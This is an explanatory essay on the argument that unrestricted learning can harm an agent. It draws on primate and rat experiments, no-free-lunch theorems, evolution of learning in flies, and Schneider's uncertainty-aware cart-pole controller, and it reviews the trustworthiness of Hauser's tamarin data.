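# Why learning can harm an agent, and how safe learning keeps it within bounds

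## The argument that learning can make an agent worse

Safe learning is learning under restrictions that keep an agent's behaviour acceptable both during and after learning. The case for these restrictions is that an agent can have too much ability to learn, as Bryson and Hauser (2002) argued in *What Monkeys See and Don't Do*. They compared an agent's "complex and intricate" intelligence to "an island of local optimality" in a sea of behaviour that doesn't work or is even dangerous. An agent with unlimited learning can learn a way of controlling its behaviour that takes it off the island "and into deep water". They described the challenge of safe learning as "allowing an agent to adapt only enough to explore the safe territory".

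Joanna Bryson and Marc Hauser were at Harvard's Primate Cognitive Neuroscience Laboratory when they presented the paper at a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Other speakers took different approaches, and the contents list of AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* includes papers on stable control for learning machines, on aligning an agent's values with its user's, and on the "social pathologies" of adaptive agents. Bryson and Hauser's paper sets out a research programme. They had not observed learning harm an artificial agent, and they describe the island in only a few sentences, so it has to be judged as an argument.

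An agent is any system that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a monkey, a warehouse robot or a chatbot. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, and learning is a lasting change in that rule. Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, although a distant policy may be better. MIT Physics' *Good Enough Versus Even Better* gives the QWERTY keyboard as an everyday example. People starting from scratch would do better with another layout, but habits and devices are built around this one, so switching would hurt. The island represents a safe region, the set within which behaviour stays acceptable. For Bryson and Hauser, it is a set of policies.

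### What the argument needs

Written out in steps, the argument seems to need four premises:

1. Good behaviour fills only a small part of what the agent could learn.
2. Unrestricted learning can reach the rest.
3. The learning signal, meaning the feedback that drives the changes, does not reliably hold the agent in the good part or bring it back.
4. Leaving the good part is costly or irreversible.

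The argument depends on most of what an agent could learn being unacceptable, since otherwise drift would do little damage. The reason to expect this lies in the words "complex and intricate". When many parts have to work together, there are usually more ways for them to fail than to fit. That is plausible for a robot that has to walk, see and grasp, but much less so for a device that learns one temperature setting.

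Designers can build agents for which the premise about reach is false, and many have. In reactive planning, a popular method at the time, an agent looks up its next action from what it currently perceives. It can produce new sequences of actions as the world changes, but in the same situation it does the same thing, however badly that went before. Such an agent cannot learn, so learning cannot make it worse. Bryson and Hauser wanted an agent that could learn some new behaviours but not others.

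The premise about the learning signal is the most open to objection of the four, and they offer the least support for it. An objector could reply that learning responds to feedback, so an agent whose behaviour gets worse will detect this and correct it. That is right if feedback is accurate and immediate and the danger increases gradually. But feedback follows the act, so the agent has to do the bad thing at least once to find out. Feedback can also be noisy or late, and an agent gets none about situations that have stopped arising, so a skill can decay unnoticed. In an earlier extended abstract of the same title, Bryson and Hauser (2001) argued more briefly that behaviour that can change is "almost definitionally" less reliable than behaviour that cannot. That is true if "reliable" means predictable, but an agent can be predictably bad, and a change in its behaviour is not necessarily for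 the worse.

The harm from learning would matter little if the agent could try hazardous behaviour, note the result and go back unharmed, as a program does when it practises in a simulator. In *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, the roboticist Jeff Schneider conceded that simpler and more aggressive algorithms would probably beat his cautious method if there were no disasters to avoid. The extreme case is a trap, a state from which the agent can never recover its earlier prospects. An agent that discovers a trap by entering it, even once, learns of the danger too late to avoid the harm.

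### Learning as search

Bryson and Hauser also question whether unrestricted learning could work at all. To learn a useful behaviour, an agent has to search for ways to act, the situations that call for them, and the information that tells those situations apart. The number of possibilities grows explosively. An agent that distinguishes 20 situations and has 5 possible actions in each has 5²⁰ possible policies, about 95 trillion. Trying one per second would take some three million years. Bryson (2005), in *Q & A on Specialized Learning in Primates*, explains to lay readers that an agent therefore needs information in advance about where to look, which researchers call bias. This bias helps a learner, even though it makes some things harder to learn.

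Bryson and Hauser go further and hold that reliable learning without any bias is impossible. They rely mainly on a "no free lunch" theorem. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) proved, loosely speaking, that any two learning algorithms each beat the other on equally many possible targets, provided they are scored only on cases outside their training data. This is easiest to see with three inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner that has seen two of the labels. Both 0 and 1 are consistent with what it has seen, so whichever it predicts for the third input, it is right in one of the two possible cases and wrong in the other.

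Scientists often choose between learning algorithms by cross-validation, in which they hold back part of the data and keep the algorithm that predicts it best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, pointed out that over all possible problems, keeping the algorithm that predicts worst beats keeping the best one as often as it loses to it. The same holds for search, where a method that moves away from its goal does as well as one that moves towards it. How well an algorithm performs therefore depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on.

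One objection is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* shows that, for a finite set of equally likely problems, all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if shuffling any problem's values among its points always yields a problem in the set. Sets of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, a robot that pushes slightly harder usually gets a similar result, and shuffling would destroy that pattern.

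Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) support this point in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all strings of a given length have a program at least k bits shorter than the string itself. So fewer than one random string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits, while real data sets compress heavily. They also turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks generalised even though the tables have no spatial structure. From this and similar results, they conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simple answers can serve many unrelated domains.

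Wolpert argues that an uneven distribution of problems is not by itself a reason to prefer an algorithm, because someone still has to show that the algorithm matches that distribution. Averaged over all possible distributions, any two algorithms again perform equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) argue that many standard algorithms can still be justified, because they are generic procedures that take a bias as input, in the form of a model that the user supplies for each application, and their justification is relative to that model.

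Bryson and Hauser seem to be right that a learner needs bias, but they don't seem to have shown that the bias must be narrow and specialised. Goldblum and colleagues observe that a single kind of network, the transformer, now handles tasks that each used to have a specialised system. A bias can also help an agent learn without making it safe. A preference for simple policies speeds up learning, but it doesn't rule out dangerous simple policies such as "always accelerate".

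Wolpert's search theorem holds for any performance measure that depends on the values a search has found, so we can apply it to the worst value found so far. By that measure, no search rule avoids disaster better than random trial when averaged over all possible problems. Caution therefore helps only an agent that already knows something about where the disasters lie. But the theorem covers only searches that try a new point at every step, so it doesn't apply to an agent that stays on the island by returning to behaviour it has already found acceptable.

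The result on planning that Bryson and Hauser cite is less solid. Chapman's *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (1985) analysed programs that work out a sequence of actions to achieve several goals together. Its theorems suggested that efficient general-purpose planning becomes impossible once the program can describe actions in a richer way. *When is Planning Decidable?*, by Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, found one of these theorems misleading. Whether a program can always determine if a plan exists depends on whether its language has names for finitely or infinitely many objects, not on how richly it describes actions. For a fixed set of blocks on a table, a program can always determine whether a plan exists, but it may take far too long. Bryson and Hauser were concerned with agents short of time and memory, so the correction probably does little to weaken their argument.

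They have a better argument for a bound, based on verification, which means proving or systematically checking that a behaviour satisfies a stated property. Engineers make artificial agents reliable by verifying their behaviour at length, formally or by experiment, but learning then produces behaviour that nobody has verified. The original guarantee still holds only if someone has checked in advance every behaviour the agent might acquire, or at least every likely one, and that is feasible only when the range is small. If learning may alter the choice in just two of the 20 situations above, there are 25 policies to check instead of 95 trillion. This argument holds even if few of the unverified behaviours are harmful, because nobody knows which ones are. Bryson's own designs accordingly confine learning to separate modules of the agent.

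### Dangerous states and dangerous policies

Bryson and Hauser cite Schneider for the island sentence, but his paper doesn't mention an island, and he was worried about something else. He was thinking of machines such as a production line that runs safely under a conservative controller. Its managers want it to respond faster, but they can't risk losing much output while it learns. Schneider's catastrophes are states of the world that the system must not enter even once while it gathers data, but Bryson and Hauser feared that the agent would end up with a bad policy.

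The two dangers reinforce each other, since a bad policy tends to lead to bad states, but either can occur without the other. A robot with an excellent policy can fall down the stairs on a single exploratory step, and a software assistant can learn a bad policy and run for months before a situation triggers it. A designer needs to guard against dangerous states by predicting where actions will lead and blocking some of them, and against dangerous policies by limiting what learning may change or testing each new policy before the agent acts on it.

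Recovery is different again. An engineer who has kept a copy of last week's policy can put it back in minutes, but the copy does not mend the robot. For an artificial agent, then, the premise that leaving is costly is often easier to defend for states than for policies. An animal has no copy, and for it a ruined policy may be as final as a broken leg. (With neural networks, researchers also draw the island in a third space, that of the weights, the numbers that fix the network's policy.)

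Two familiar failures resemble this one. The first is overfitting, where the function that best fits the examples a learner has seen is a poor guide to new ones. Bryson and Hauser mention it as the known exception to the belief that more learning is better, and they present the island as another. More varied examples usually help against overfitting, but they do not help an agent when collecting them is the dangerous part. The second is a badly specified reward, where the learner succeeds by a measure that assigns high scores to behaviour the designer would hate. On the island, the measure can be correct and the agent still comes to harm while pursuing a high score or finding out what the scores are. In practice the failures overlap, because a bad reward is one reason the learning signal may fail to keep an agent's behaviour within bounds.

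### Eleven behaviours

A toy example has none of these complications. An agent chooses one of eleven numbered behaviours each round. Each behaviour stands for a whole policy, and neighbouring numbers stand for slightly different policies. The agent learns a behaviour's true value by trying it.

| Behaviour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
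| Worth | −100 | −100 | 8 | 10 | 8 | −100 | −100 | 5 | 15 | 5 | −100 |

The safe behaviours form two islands, 2 to 4 and 7 to 9. An agent that knows nothing and picks at random meets disaster with probability 5/11, about 45%, and a random trial is worth about −41 on average. Its chance of getting through three such trials unharmed is about 16%. An agent confined to 2, 3 and 4 tries all three, settles on 3 and collects 10 a round without harm, but it never finds behaviour 8, which yields 15. Behaviour 3 is a local optimum, since both its neighbours are worse, and nothing the agent can observe from there suggests that behaviour 8 is better.

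The main objection to safe learning is that a bound can keep an agent's behavior mediocre and prevent it from gathering the evidence that would show this. Bryson and Hauser accepted this drawback, expecting that safe agents "will sometimes fail to exploit potentially useful behaviors". The example also favors the bound, because whoever set it knew where the water was. If they had set it one step too wide, at 2 to 5, every random trial within it would have a one-in-four chance of disaster.

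The strength of the objection depends on what −100 stands for. Suppose it is a loss the agent can recover from. Walking from 3 to 8 one step at a time means passing through 5 and 6, and over those steps the agent earns 227 less than it would have by staying at 3. It then earns 5 more per round than it would have at 3, so it is ahead by its 46th round at behaviour 8. A designer who expected the agent to run for years would be foolish to forbid the crossing. But if −100 means the end of the agent, it never gets past 5 to reach the gains at 8.

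The same holds when the agent tries a single unknown behaviour. Suppose it has 100 rounds left and the behaviour will turn out to be worth either 15 or −100. If the agent can return to behaviour 3 after a failure, trying the new one is better on average once the chance of success exceeds about 18%. If failure ends everything, the chance must exceed about 69%, and this threshold never drops below two in three, however many rounds remain. With only one round left, the threshold is 96% in both cases. Bryson argued in *Modularity and Specialized Learning* that adaptation is worth the risks of changing a complicated intelligence only if it is "very likely" to improve performance. On these figures, that is sound advice for an agent that cannot return or has little time left, but far too cautious for one that can return and has many rounds left.

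## Animals that fail to learn, and what their limits protect

Much of the support for the island argument comes from animals that fail to learn things they seem able to learn. Bryson and Hauser pointed out that even monkeys persistently fail in this way, and that poor perception and task complexity don't always explain why. They proposed that failing to learn in some contexts may be an adaptation that protects "the overall quality of an agent's intelligence". An animal whose habits work well in nearly all situations could end up worse off if it changed them after a few unusual experiences. In this case, the safe region is the animal's established repertoire of policies.

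### Three puzzles for tamarins

Their main examples are three experiments with cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys. In the first, food lies inside a transparent box with one open side, which faces a different way from trial to trial. Human infants under about seven months reach straight for the food and repeatedly hit the clear wall. Santos and colleagues (1999) found in *Constraints on problem solving and inhibition* that adult tamarins do the same. But tamarins that had first trained with an opaque box performed perfectly on the transparent one. So the tamarins were able to reach round to the opening with the food in view, but they failed to discover this solution while they could see the food.

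In the second experiment, a tamarin pulls one of two cloths to bring food within reach. In *Problem solving and functional design features*, Hauser, Kralik and Botto-Mahan (1999) used some problems in which the food lay on one cloth but beside the other, and some in which only one cloth had a gap in it. Once the tamarins had learned a problem, the experimenters changed the colour, texture, shape and size of the cloth and the food. The tamarins mostly did as well as before, even on the first trial, although they needed explicit training to handle a narrow vertical gap. But Bryson and Hauser report that when a large piece of food was out of reach and a small one was obtainable, tamarins pulled the cloth that went with the large piece, even though they had shown elsewhere that they knew such food wouldn't come.

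The third puzzle is adapted from one that the psychologist Bruce Hood devised for children. He dropped a ball into one of up to three intertwined opaque tubes, each leading to a cup that was not directly below its top. Children between 2 and 4½ tended to look directly below where the ball was dropped. *Hoods Gravity Rules* (2023) describes them as repeating this error trial after trial, although they saw each time where the ball had ended up. Tamarins make the same mistake with food and a single S-shaped tube. *What Guides a Search for Food That Has Disappeared?* (Hauser, Williams and colleagues, 2001) reports that when the tube was laid flat, the systematic error vanished and the tamarins did better.

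In the published results, tamarins with experience of the flat tube showed less bias on the upright one, though they still failed overall. Bryson and Hauser put it more starkly, writing that tamarins can't use what they learn from the flat tube when they go back to the upright one. The results look more like evidence of a strong expectation that experience can weaken than of a block on learning. Hauser and colleagues also concluded that tamarins have a more general difficulty with food that moves out of sight, which could explain the failure more simply.

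### Rats and pigeons

The best-known evidence for limits on learning comes from rats. In *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a flash and a click at each lick. Some rats were then made ill with X-rays or a toxin, and others were given shocks. When the flavour and the flash-and-click were later tested separately, the rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but mostly ignored the flash and click, while the rats that had been shocked avoided the flash and click but mostly ignored the flavour. Both groups had met both kinds of cue, so whether they learned to avoid a cue depended on the consequence it was paired with.

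Pigeons can learn to peck a key to avoid a shock, but they have difficulty without help. *Escape and Avoidance of Shock by Pigeons Pecking a Key* (Hineline and Rachlin, 1969) reports pigeons that learned to do this after patient shaping by the experimenters. Bryson and Hauser cite that paper but claim, too strongly, that pigeons can learn to peck for food but not to avoid a shock. *A Failure To Transfer Control Of Keypecking From Food Reinforcement To Escape* (1973) describes what happened without such shaping. Three pigeons that already pecked a key for food moved to a schedule on which pecks would prevent or end shocks, and by the sixth session they had almost stopped pecking. After 24 more sessions with food, they returned to the shock schedule and stopped by the fourth session.

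A second experiment from the same year suggests why. In *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973), a lit key signalled either food or a shock, and a peck cancelled whichever was coming. When different colours signalled food and shock, the pigeons pecked at the food colour, which lost them the food, but not at the shock colour, so they were shocked. Pecking seems to be part of feeding, and a signal for food triggers it almost regardless of the result. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes how Brown and Jenkins discovered this effect by lighting a key shortly before delivering grain, without requiring the birds to do anything. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key at least once in 160 trials.

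### What the failures might mean

Santos and colleagues attributed the clear-box errors to weak inhibition. On this reading, the tamarin never finds the opening because it can't stop reaching for the food, not because it has a safeguard against learning. Research on the brain gives this some support. Diamond, Zola-Morgan and Squire (1989) found that monkeys with damage to the hippocampus, a region needed for memory, failed a memory test but solved the box problem quickly. They took this to strengthen the view that infants improve at the box because part of the prefrontal cortex matures.

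But tamarins can sometimes hold back. In *Inhibitory Control and Response Selection in Problem Solving*, Kralik (2005) offered four tamarins a choice between one piece of food and three. They kept choosing three and got nothing, although choosing one would have brought them three. When choosing one piece brought them only that piece, all four learned to choose it. A general inability to resist the larger amount can't explain both results. Bryson and Hauser had already distinguished a general failure of inhibition from giving the wrong behaviour a higher priority in a particular context, and they focused their research mainly on these two possibilities.

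Tamarins may also simply lack the capacity to solve the tube task, and this explanation is hard to dismiss. Neiworth, Steinmark and colleagues (2003), in *A Test of Object Permanence in a New World Monkey Species*, tested tamarins in a different laboratory. An experimenter hid food in a small closed container, moved the container to one or more of three upturned cups and left the food under one of them. The seven tamarins had only nine trials on each test, but they chose the right cup more often than expected by chance. They can therefore keep track of food they can't see moving. The cups stood side by side on a cart, though, so the result doesn't show that tamarins can work out where food goes when it falls through a bent tube.

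Macaques may sometimes fail to act on what they know. Bryson and Hauser describe free-ranging rhesus macaques that saw fruit drop behind a screen towards a table and then searched under the table. When experimenters instead showed them the outcome, the macaques looked longer at fruit on the ground than at fruit on the table, as if surprised to see it on the ground. If looking time measures expectation, the macaques searched under the table even though they expected the fruit to be on top of it.

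The most serious rival explanation comes from Bryson and Hauser's own paper. Many psychologists once assumed that a single general process lets an animal associate any stimulus with any response, and they explained the failures of rats and pigeons as restraints on that process to prevent dangerous associations. Bryson and Hauser report that later research "indicated the inverse" and showed that animals have specialised systems for forming the associations that matter. A rat, for example, learns to avoid a poison after one experience, through a mechanism in the part of the amygdala that deals with smell. On this account, animals never had a general learning process that needed such restraints.

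The difference may not matter much to an engineer, since either way the rat doesn't blame its illness on a noise and keep drinking the poison. But it matters a good deal for the hypothesis that the limits exist because learning is dangerous. To test it, researchers would have to remove a limit and see whether the rest of the animal's behaviour got worse, which none of these experiments did. The opaque-box training came closest, because it got tamarins past their limit, but the only effect Santos and colleagues report is that the tamarins got the food.

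The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because poor learning counts as evidence of protection and good learning is compatible with it too. Bryson and Hauser suggest that primates may have become good learners through sexual selection, which can favour otherwise harmful traits, and may therefore have evolved especially good safeguards.

### How far Hauser's data can be trusted

Hauser took part in all three tamarin experiments, and his record is a reason for caution about their results. In 2010 Harvard found eight instances of misconduct, and he resigned in 2011, according to Harvard Magazine's *Research misconduct by former Harvard professor Marc Hauser reported*. Retraction Watch's *“Misrepresentation,” “reckless disregard for basic scientific standards”* summarises Harvard's 85-page report, which describes cases where he changed data to show a desired effect.

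The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees research that the Public Health Service funds, published its own conclusions in the Federal Register's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2012). There are six findings:

- Hauser published fabricated data in a 2002 paper on whether cotton-top tamarins can tell sound patterns apart. He retracted it in 2010.
- He falsified the scoring of tamarins' responses to strings of consonants and vowels, in two experiments that he never published.
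- He misdescribed the scoring of tamarins' responses to artificial grammar in early versions of a manuscript, which he and his collaborators corrected before publication.
- He misreported one experiment on whether rhesus macaques understand human gestures, giving 31 successes out of 40 where the records showed 27.
- He accepted responsibility for a false statement about how the experimenters identified individual macaques in a study of goal-directed action.
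- He changed the scoring of an unpublished sound experiment with macaques. Of the 36 scores that differed from the original, 29 moved in the direction he had predicted.

Hauser neither admitted nor denied misconduct in the settlement. None of the findings concerns the clear box, the cloths or the tube, but this is weak reassurance. The investigation did not set out to certify his other work, and the retracted paper used the same species and appeared in the same year as the island argument.

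If the tamarin data turned out to be wrong, some findings would suffer more than others. Infants also make the clear-box error, children also make the tube error, and the rat and pigeon results come from other laboratories. The cloth-pulling results have no independent support here. The macaques' looking times have some, since Bryson and Hauser report that studies of children have found similar contradictions between searching and looking. But the macaque results still deserve extra suspicion because they depend on an observer scoring an animal's reactions, as several of the falsified results did.

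### Why evolution replaces learning

An animal may also fail to learn a behaviour that its ancestors had to learn, because it now inherits that behaviour. The Baldwin effect is the idea that learning can guide this change. Individuals that can learn a useful behaviour survive while the genes for it are still incomplete, and selection then favours those that need to learn less of it, because inheritance is faster and more reliable. Bryson and Hauser describe learning as evolution's last resort, which persists where the necessary information can't be inherited. For example, a bee can't inherit the positions of the landmarks around its hive, and a barn owl chick has to match its hearing to its vision because the match depends on how large its head grows.

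Hinton and Nowlan (1987) showed how this could work in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. Each of their simulated organisms has 20 switches, and only one setting of all 20 is useful. Genes fix some switches and leave the rest open, and the organism guesses at the open ones for up to 1,000 trials. Without learning, an organism has about a one in a million chance of being born with the useful setting, and one with 19 correct switches does no better than one with none, so selection cannot favor organisms that are partly correct.

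Learning turns this spike into a slope. An organism scores 1 + 19*n*/1000, where *n* is the number of trials left after it finds the right setting. If ten switches are correct from birth and ten are open, it needs about 1,024 guesses on average. Some organisms never find the setting, and the average score is about 8. With three open switches, an organism needs about eight guesses and scores about 19.8. With none, it scores 20. Selection therefore favours inherited settings strongly at first but hardly at all by the end, and many switches stayed open in the simulation. Bryson and Hauser infer that there is no selection pressure to replace learning that always works.

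A wrong guess in this simulation only wastes time, but inherited behaviour still replaces learning. So an animal's failure to learn something isn't evidence that learning it would have been dangerous.

### Flies bred for learning

Biologists have since watched learning evolve. In *Experimental Evolution of Learning Ability in Fruit Flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) let flies sample two fruit-flavoured media for laying eggs, one of which contained bitter quinine. Hours later they offered both media without quinine and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the medium that had not been bitter. They repeated this for 51 generations. From about the fifteenth, the flies clearly avoided the medium that had been bitter, and tests showed that they learned faster and remembered better.

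The flies' improved learning came with disadvantages. Mery and Kawecki (2003) reported in *A Fitness Cost of Learning Ability in Drosophila melanogaster* that larvae from the better-learning populations competed less well than larvae from control populations. In *Learning Ability and Longevity*, Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008) found that flies selected for learning lived 15% shorter lives on average. Conversely, flies from populations selected for long life learned almost 40% less well when young.

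These harms come from being able to learn. The larvae were worse off whether or not they ever used the ability, and a fly is worse off even if everything it learns is true. Bryson and Hauser worried that an animal would learn the wrong thing, which could happen even if the ability itself did no harm. Either problem could produce animals with limited learning, so an animal that learns little may only be saving energy.

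Dunlap and Stephens (2009) came closer to studying the danger of learning the wrong thing in *Components of Change in the Evolution of Learning and Unlearned Preference*. A fly with an inborn preference for orange is right with probability *f*, the fraction of generations in which orange is the better medium. A fly that follows its own experience is right with probability *r*, the fraction of the time that experience points to the better medium. Learning is therefore an advantage only if *r* is greater than *f*. If orange is better 90% of the time and experience is right 75% of the time, the learner errs two and a half times as often as the fly with the inborn preference. Dunlap and Stephens varied both quantities in populations of flies over 30 generations, and found that some patterns of change favoured learning while others selected against it.

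In *Experimental Evolution of Prepared Learning* (2014), the same two researchers recreated something like Garcia and Koelling's result. They paired quinine with colours and with odours, and made one kind of pairing more reliable than the other. After 40 generations, the flies learned better about whichever kind of cue had been more reliable for their ancestors.

The fly experiment is the best evidence that evolution can limit learning because experience misleads. It still differs considerably from the island example, because the loss is a somewhat lower rate of success rather than a catastrophe, and the experimenters chose which eggs would survive. The experiment shows that limits can arise this way, but not that the tamarins' limits did.

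### Learning in compartments

Bryson and Hauser started from Behavior-Oriented Design (BOD), a method Bryson had developed for building robots and virtual characters. It divides an agent into behaviour modules. Each module produces a few actions and has its own perception and its own memory, structured for its task. In their example of a robot that moves about and grasps things, one module's memory tracks what the robot is looking at and changes from moment to moment. Another stores settings for the arm motors, which it might learn once and then adjust slowly as the arm wears. A third learns a map. All learning happens inside modules, so learning about the map can't change the arm settings.

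The modules run at the same time and can conflict, for instance when grasping requires the robot to keep still and navigation requires it to move on. A separate module then decides which action goes ahead, following a fixed plan written by the programmer. This design limits the kinds of things the agent can learn, but it doesn't check what the agent learns. The navigation module can still learn a wrong map and take the robot down a stairwell, unless the plan gives higher priority to some other behaviour, such as stopping at edges.

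BOD in this form couldn't reproduce the monkeys' behaviour because it didn't let an agent add new behaviours or change its priorities. Bryson and Hauser proposed letting the plan module learn priorities too, and creating new modules by copying an old one and changing its settings. They expected these changes to be relatively minor. The changes to the software may be minor, but the design was verifiable in large part because the plan was fixed. A programmer who gives ten behaviours a fixed order of priority has only that order to check, whereas an agent that can learn any order has 3,628,800 possibilities. Copying modules is more cautious than learning priorities, because a new behaviour starts out similar to one that works.

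### A model of monkeys' mistakes

Bryson and Leong (2006), in *Primate errors in transitive ‘inference’*, also studied how priorities are learned, by modelling squirrel monkeys that had learned to choose between five coloured objects, A to E. The monkeys trained only on neighbouring pairs, with a reward for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. Monkeys that master these pairs usually go on to choose B over D without training on that pair, as if they had inferred the order. But when they choose among three objects, they make systematic errors that real inference wouldn't produce.

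The model has two tiers. The first holds a weight for each object and directs attention to whichever object present has the largest weight. The second holds two weights for each object, one for selecting it and one for avoiding it. Avoiding an object means choosing something else at random. After a correct choice, the model adds a fixed amount to the weight it used, unless that weight already exceeds the competing weight by a set margin. After a wrong choice, it adds the same amount to the competing weight. It then rescales the weights to sum to one. The two tiers learn separately.

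A monkey that learns well ends up with a short list of rules in order of priority, such as "select A", then "avoid E", then "avoid D". Averaged over the possible lists, these rules predict that monkeys facing three objects will choose the highest 75% of the time, the middle one 25% and the lowest never. Real monkeys chose them 78%, 22% and 1% of the time. An earlier model by Harris and McGonigle, which had the rules but no learning, had already achieved this excellent fit. Bryson and Leong added an account of how monkeys acquire the rules, or fail to.

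| Subjects | Training | Learned all the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated monkeys | Pairs in random order | 56 of 288 (19%) |
| Simulated monkeys | Pairs in phases, one at a time at first | 254 of 288 (88%) |
| Real monkeys | In phases | 5 of 7 (71%) |

With only seven real monkeys, the difference between 71% and 88% means little. Bryson and Leong also had no data on real monkeys that trained without phases, so nobody knows whether the 19% is realistic.

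The failures are an example of a local optimum. A typical failing agent has learned to select D and to avoid C, and gives these two rules top priority. Selecting D is right when the other object is E, and avoiding C is right when the other object is B. But when C and D appear together, both rules lead the agent to take D, which is wrong. It gets three pairs out of four right, and shifting priority between the two rules doesn't help. A simpler model with one tier, which only ranked the objects, learned the order perfectly whenever its margin was small enough. Bryson and Leong complained that earlier models "learn too well" to resemble monkeys.

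Later experiments count against the idea that monkeys solve this task by association. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2019), in *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*, gave four macaques seven-item lists in which the items that were correct most often earned the least water. A learner that goes by expected reward never got above 60% correct under any settings, but the macaques learned the order. Lazareva, Gazes and colleagues (2020), in *Associative models fail to characterize transitive inference performance in rhesus monkeys*, fitted two associative models to data from 12 macaques. The models predicted worse-than-chance performance on new pairs from the middle of the list, but the animals did well on them.

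Neither group tested the two-tier model, and the water experiment may not count against it, because the model's learning rule adds the same amount for one drop as for six. A greater difficulty for the model is that monkeys do better the further apart two items are in the list. Lazareva and colleagues found this effect to be robust in their macaques. To explain it, Bryson and Leong had to add the assumption that similar weights take longer to compare, and they had not yet simulated the effect.

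None of this work tested safety. Bryson and Leong measured how closely their agents' errors matched those of monkeys, not whether the two separate tiers protected anything. *Modelling Primate Intelligence and Social Behaviour*, a web page listing the output of Bryson's research group, AmonI, up to 2018, mentions an extension of the model to the tube task but no experiment in which bounded learning kept an agent from harm. The simulations could hardly have shown this, because the worst outcome for a simulated monkey was a buzzer instead of a peanut.

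## A cart and pole that must not fall while a controller learns

In an experiment that Schneider presented in 1996, a simulated cart carries a hinged pole that one bad push can knock over. The controller can already balance the pole and move the cart slowly. It has to learn to move the cart quickly to a new position, and the pole must not fall even once during learning.

The state consists of the pole's angle, the speed at which it turns, the cart's position and the cart's speed. The safe region is a set of these states. Schneider counted any state beyond fixed limits as a failure, including one with the pole more than 1 radian (57°) from upright. The penalty at each time step is the sum of the squares of the four numbers plus a small amount for force, so a cart standing still 17 units from its goal adds 289 per step. Dropping the pole ends the run and adds a million to the total penalty.

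### Two controllers that drop the pole

Schneider started with a linear controller, which sets the force on the cart by adding up fixed multiples of the four numbers. He derived it from only 20 data points, recorded while random forces nudged the cart. It balanced the pole easily. It also brought the cart to the goal from 10 units away, though the cart passed it several times before coming to rest. When the cart started farther away, the pole fell.

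He then used this controller to gather 50 new data points, starting the cart 1 unit from the goal and adding random pushes. He built a more flexible model from these points by locally weighted regression, which predicts the effect of a push mainly from recorded cases that resemble the present one. A case at distance *d* has a weight proportional to exp(−*d*²/*K*), where *K* sets how fast the weight falls with distance. With *K* = 1, a case at distance 1 has 37% of the weight of an exact match, and a case at distance 2 has 2%.

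A planner turned this model into a policy by dynamic programming. It divided the possible states into a grid of 9,801 points, considered 15 forces at each, and swept over the grid repeatedly with this rule:

*V*(*x*) ← min over *u* of [ *L*(*x*, *u*) + *V*(*f̂*(*x*, *u*)) ]

Here *V*(*x*) is the lowest total cost of getting from state *x* to the goal, *L*(*x*, *u*) is the cost of one step with force *u*, and *f̂*(*x*, *u*) is the next state the model predicts. The rule treats that prediction as certain.

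The resulting policy was hardly better than the linear controller. It worked from 12 units away but dropped the pole from further out. To move a cart fast, a controller has to let the pole lean in the direction of travel and then catch it. But the 50 data points came from a cart that stayed near its goal, with the pole close to upright. The optimal path in the model went through angles and swings far from any of these data, where the predictions were little more than guesses. Schneider thought this was a common problem, because a flexible model needs data from a wide range of states that are difficult to gather safely.

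### Averaging over the uncertainty

Schneider's solution was to also use the uncertainty of each prediction. Bayesian locally weighted regression gives a spread of possible next states, with a probability for each. The spread is narrow near the data and wide elsewhere, and it stays well defined even where there are no data. Schneider considered it at least as important that a model "predicts its own ignorance" there as that it predicts well where data are plentiful.

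The planner can then average over all the possible next states:

*V*(*x*) ← min over *u* of [ *L*(*x*, *u*) + E[*V*(*f*(*x*, *u*))] ]

E stands for the average, weighted by the model's probabilities. Suppose a hard push would save 2,000 if the model's best guess is right, but has a 1% chance of dropping the pole. The first rule leaves out that chance, so the planner selects the hard push. Under the second rule, the chance adds 1% of a million, or 10,000, which is more than the 2,000 saved, so the planner selects a gentler push. Schneider's planner used the first rule wherever the spread was much narrower than the grid spacing, and the second everywhere else.

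| Controller | Data points | Result from 17 units away |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | Pole falls |
| Planner that takes predictions as certain | 50 | Pole falls |
| Cautious planner, first run | 50 | Cost 12,393 |
| Cautious planner, second run | 221 | Cost 7,114 |
| Cautious planner, third run | 272 | Cost 6,270 |

Both planners began with the same 50 data points, so their different treatment of uncertainty explains why only one dropped the pole. On its first run, the cautious planner kept the pole within 0.13 radians (about 7°) of upright and let the cart overshoot the goal by a long way to avoid braking hard. Each run supplied data on slightly bolder movements, which narrowed the spread over a wider range of states, so the next plan was faster. The cost had halved by the third run and didn't improve significantly after that.

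These three runs are good evidence about why the first planner failed but weak evidence of safety, because they all began from the same starting position in one simulation. A controller that dropped the pole one time in five would still get through three runs about half the time. The planner also has no rule against dropping the pole. It minimises average cost, so it will choose a plan with a half-percent chance of a fall whenever that reduces other costs by more than 5,000.

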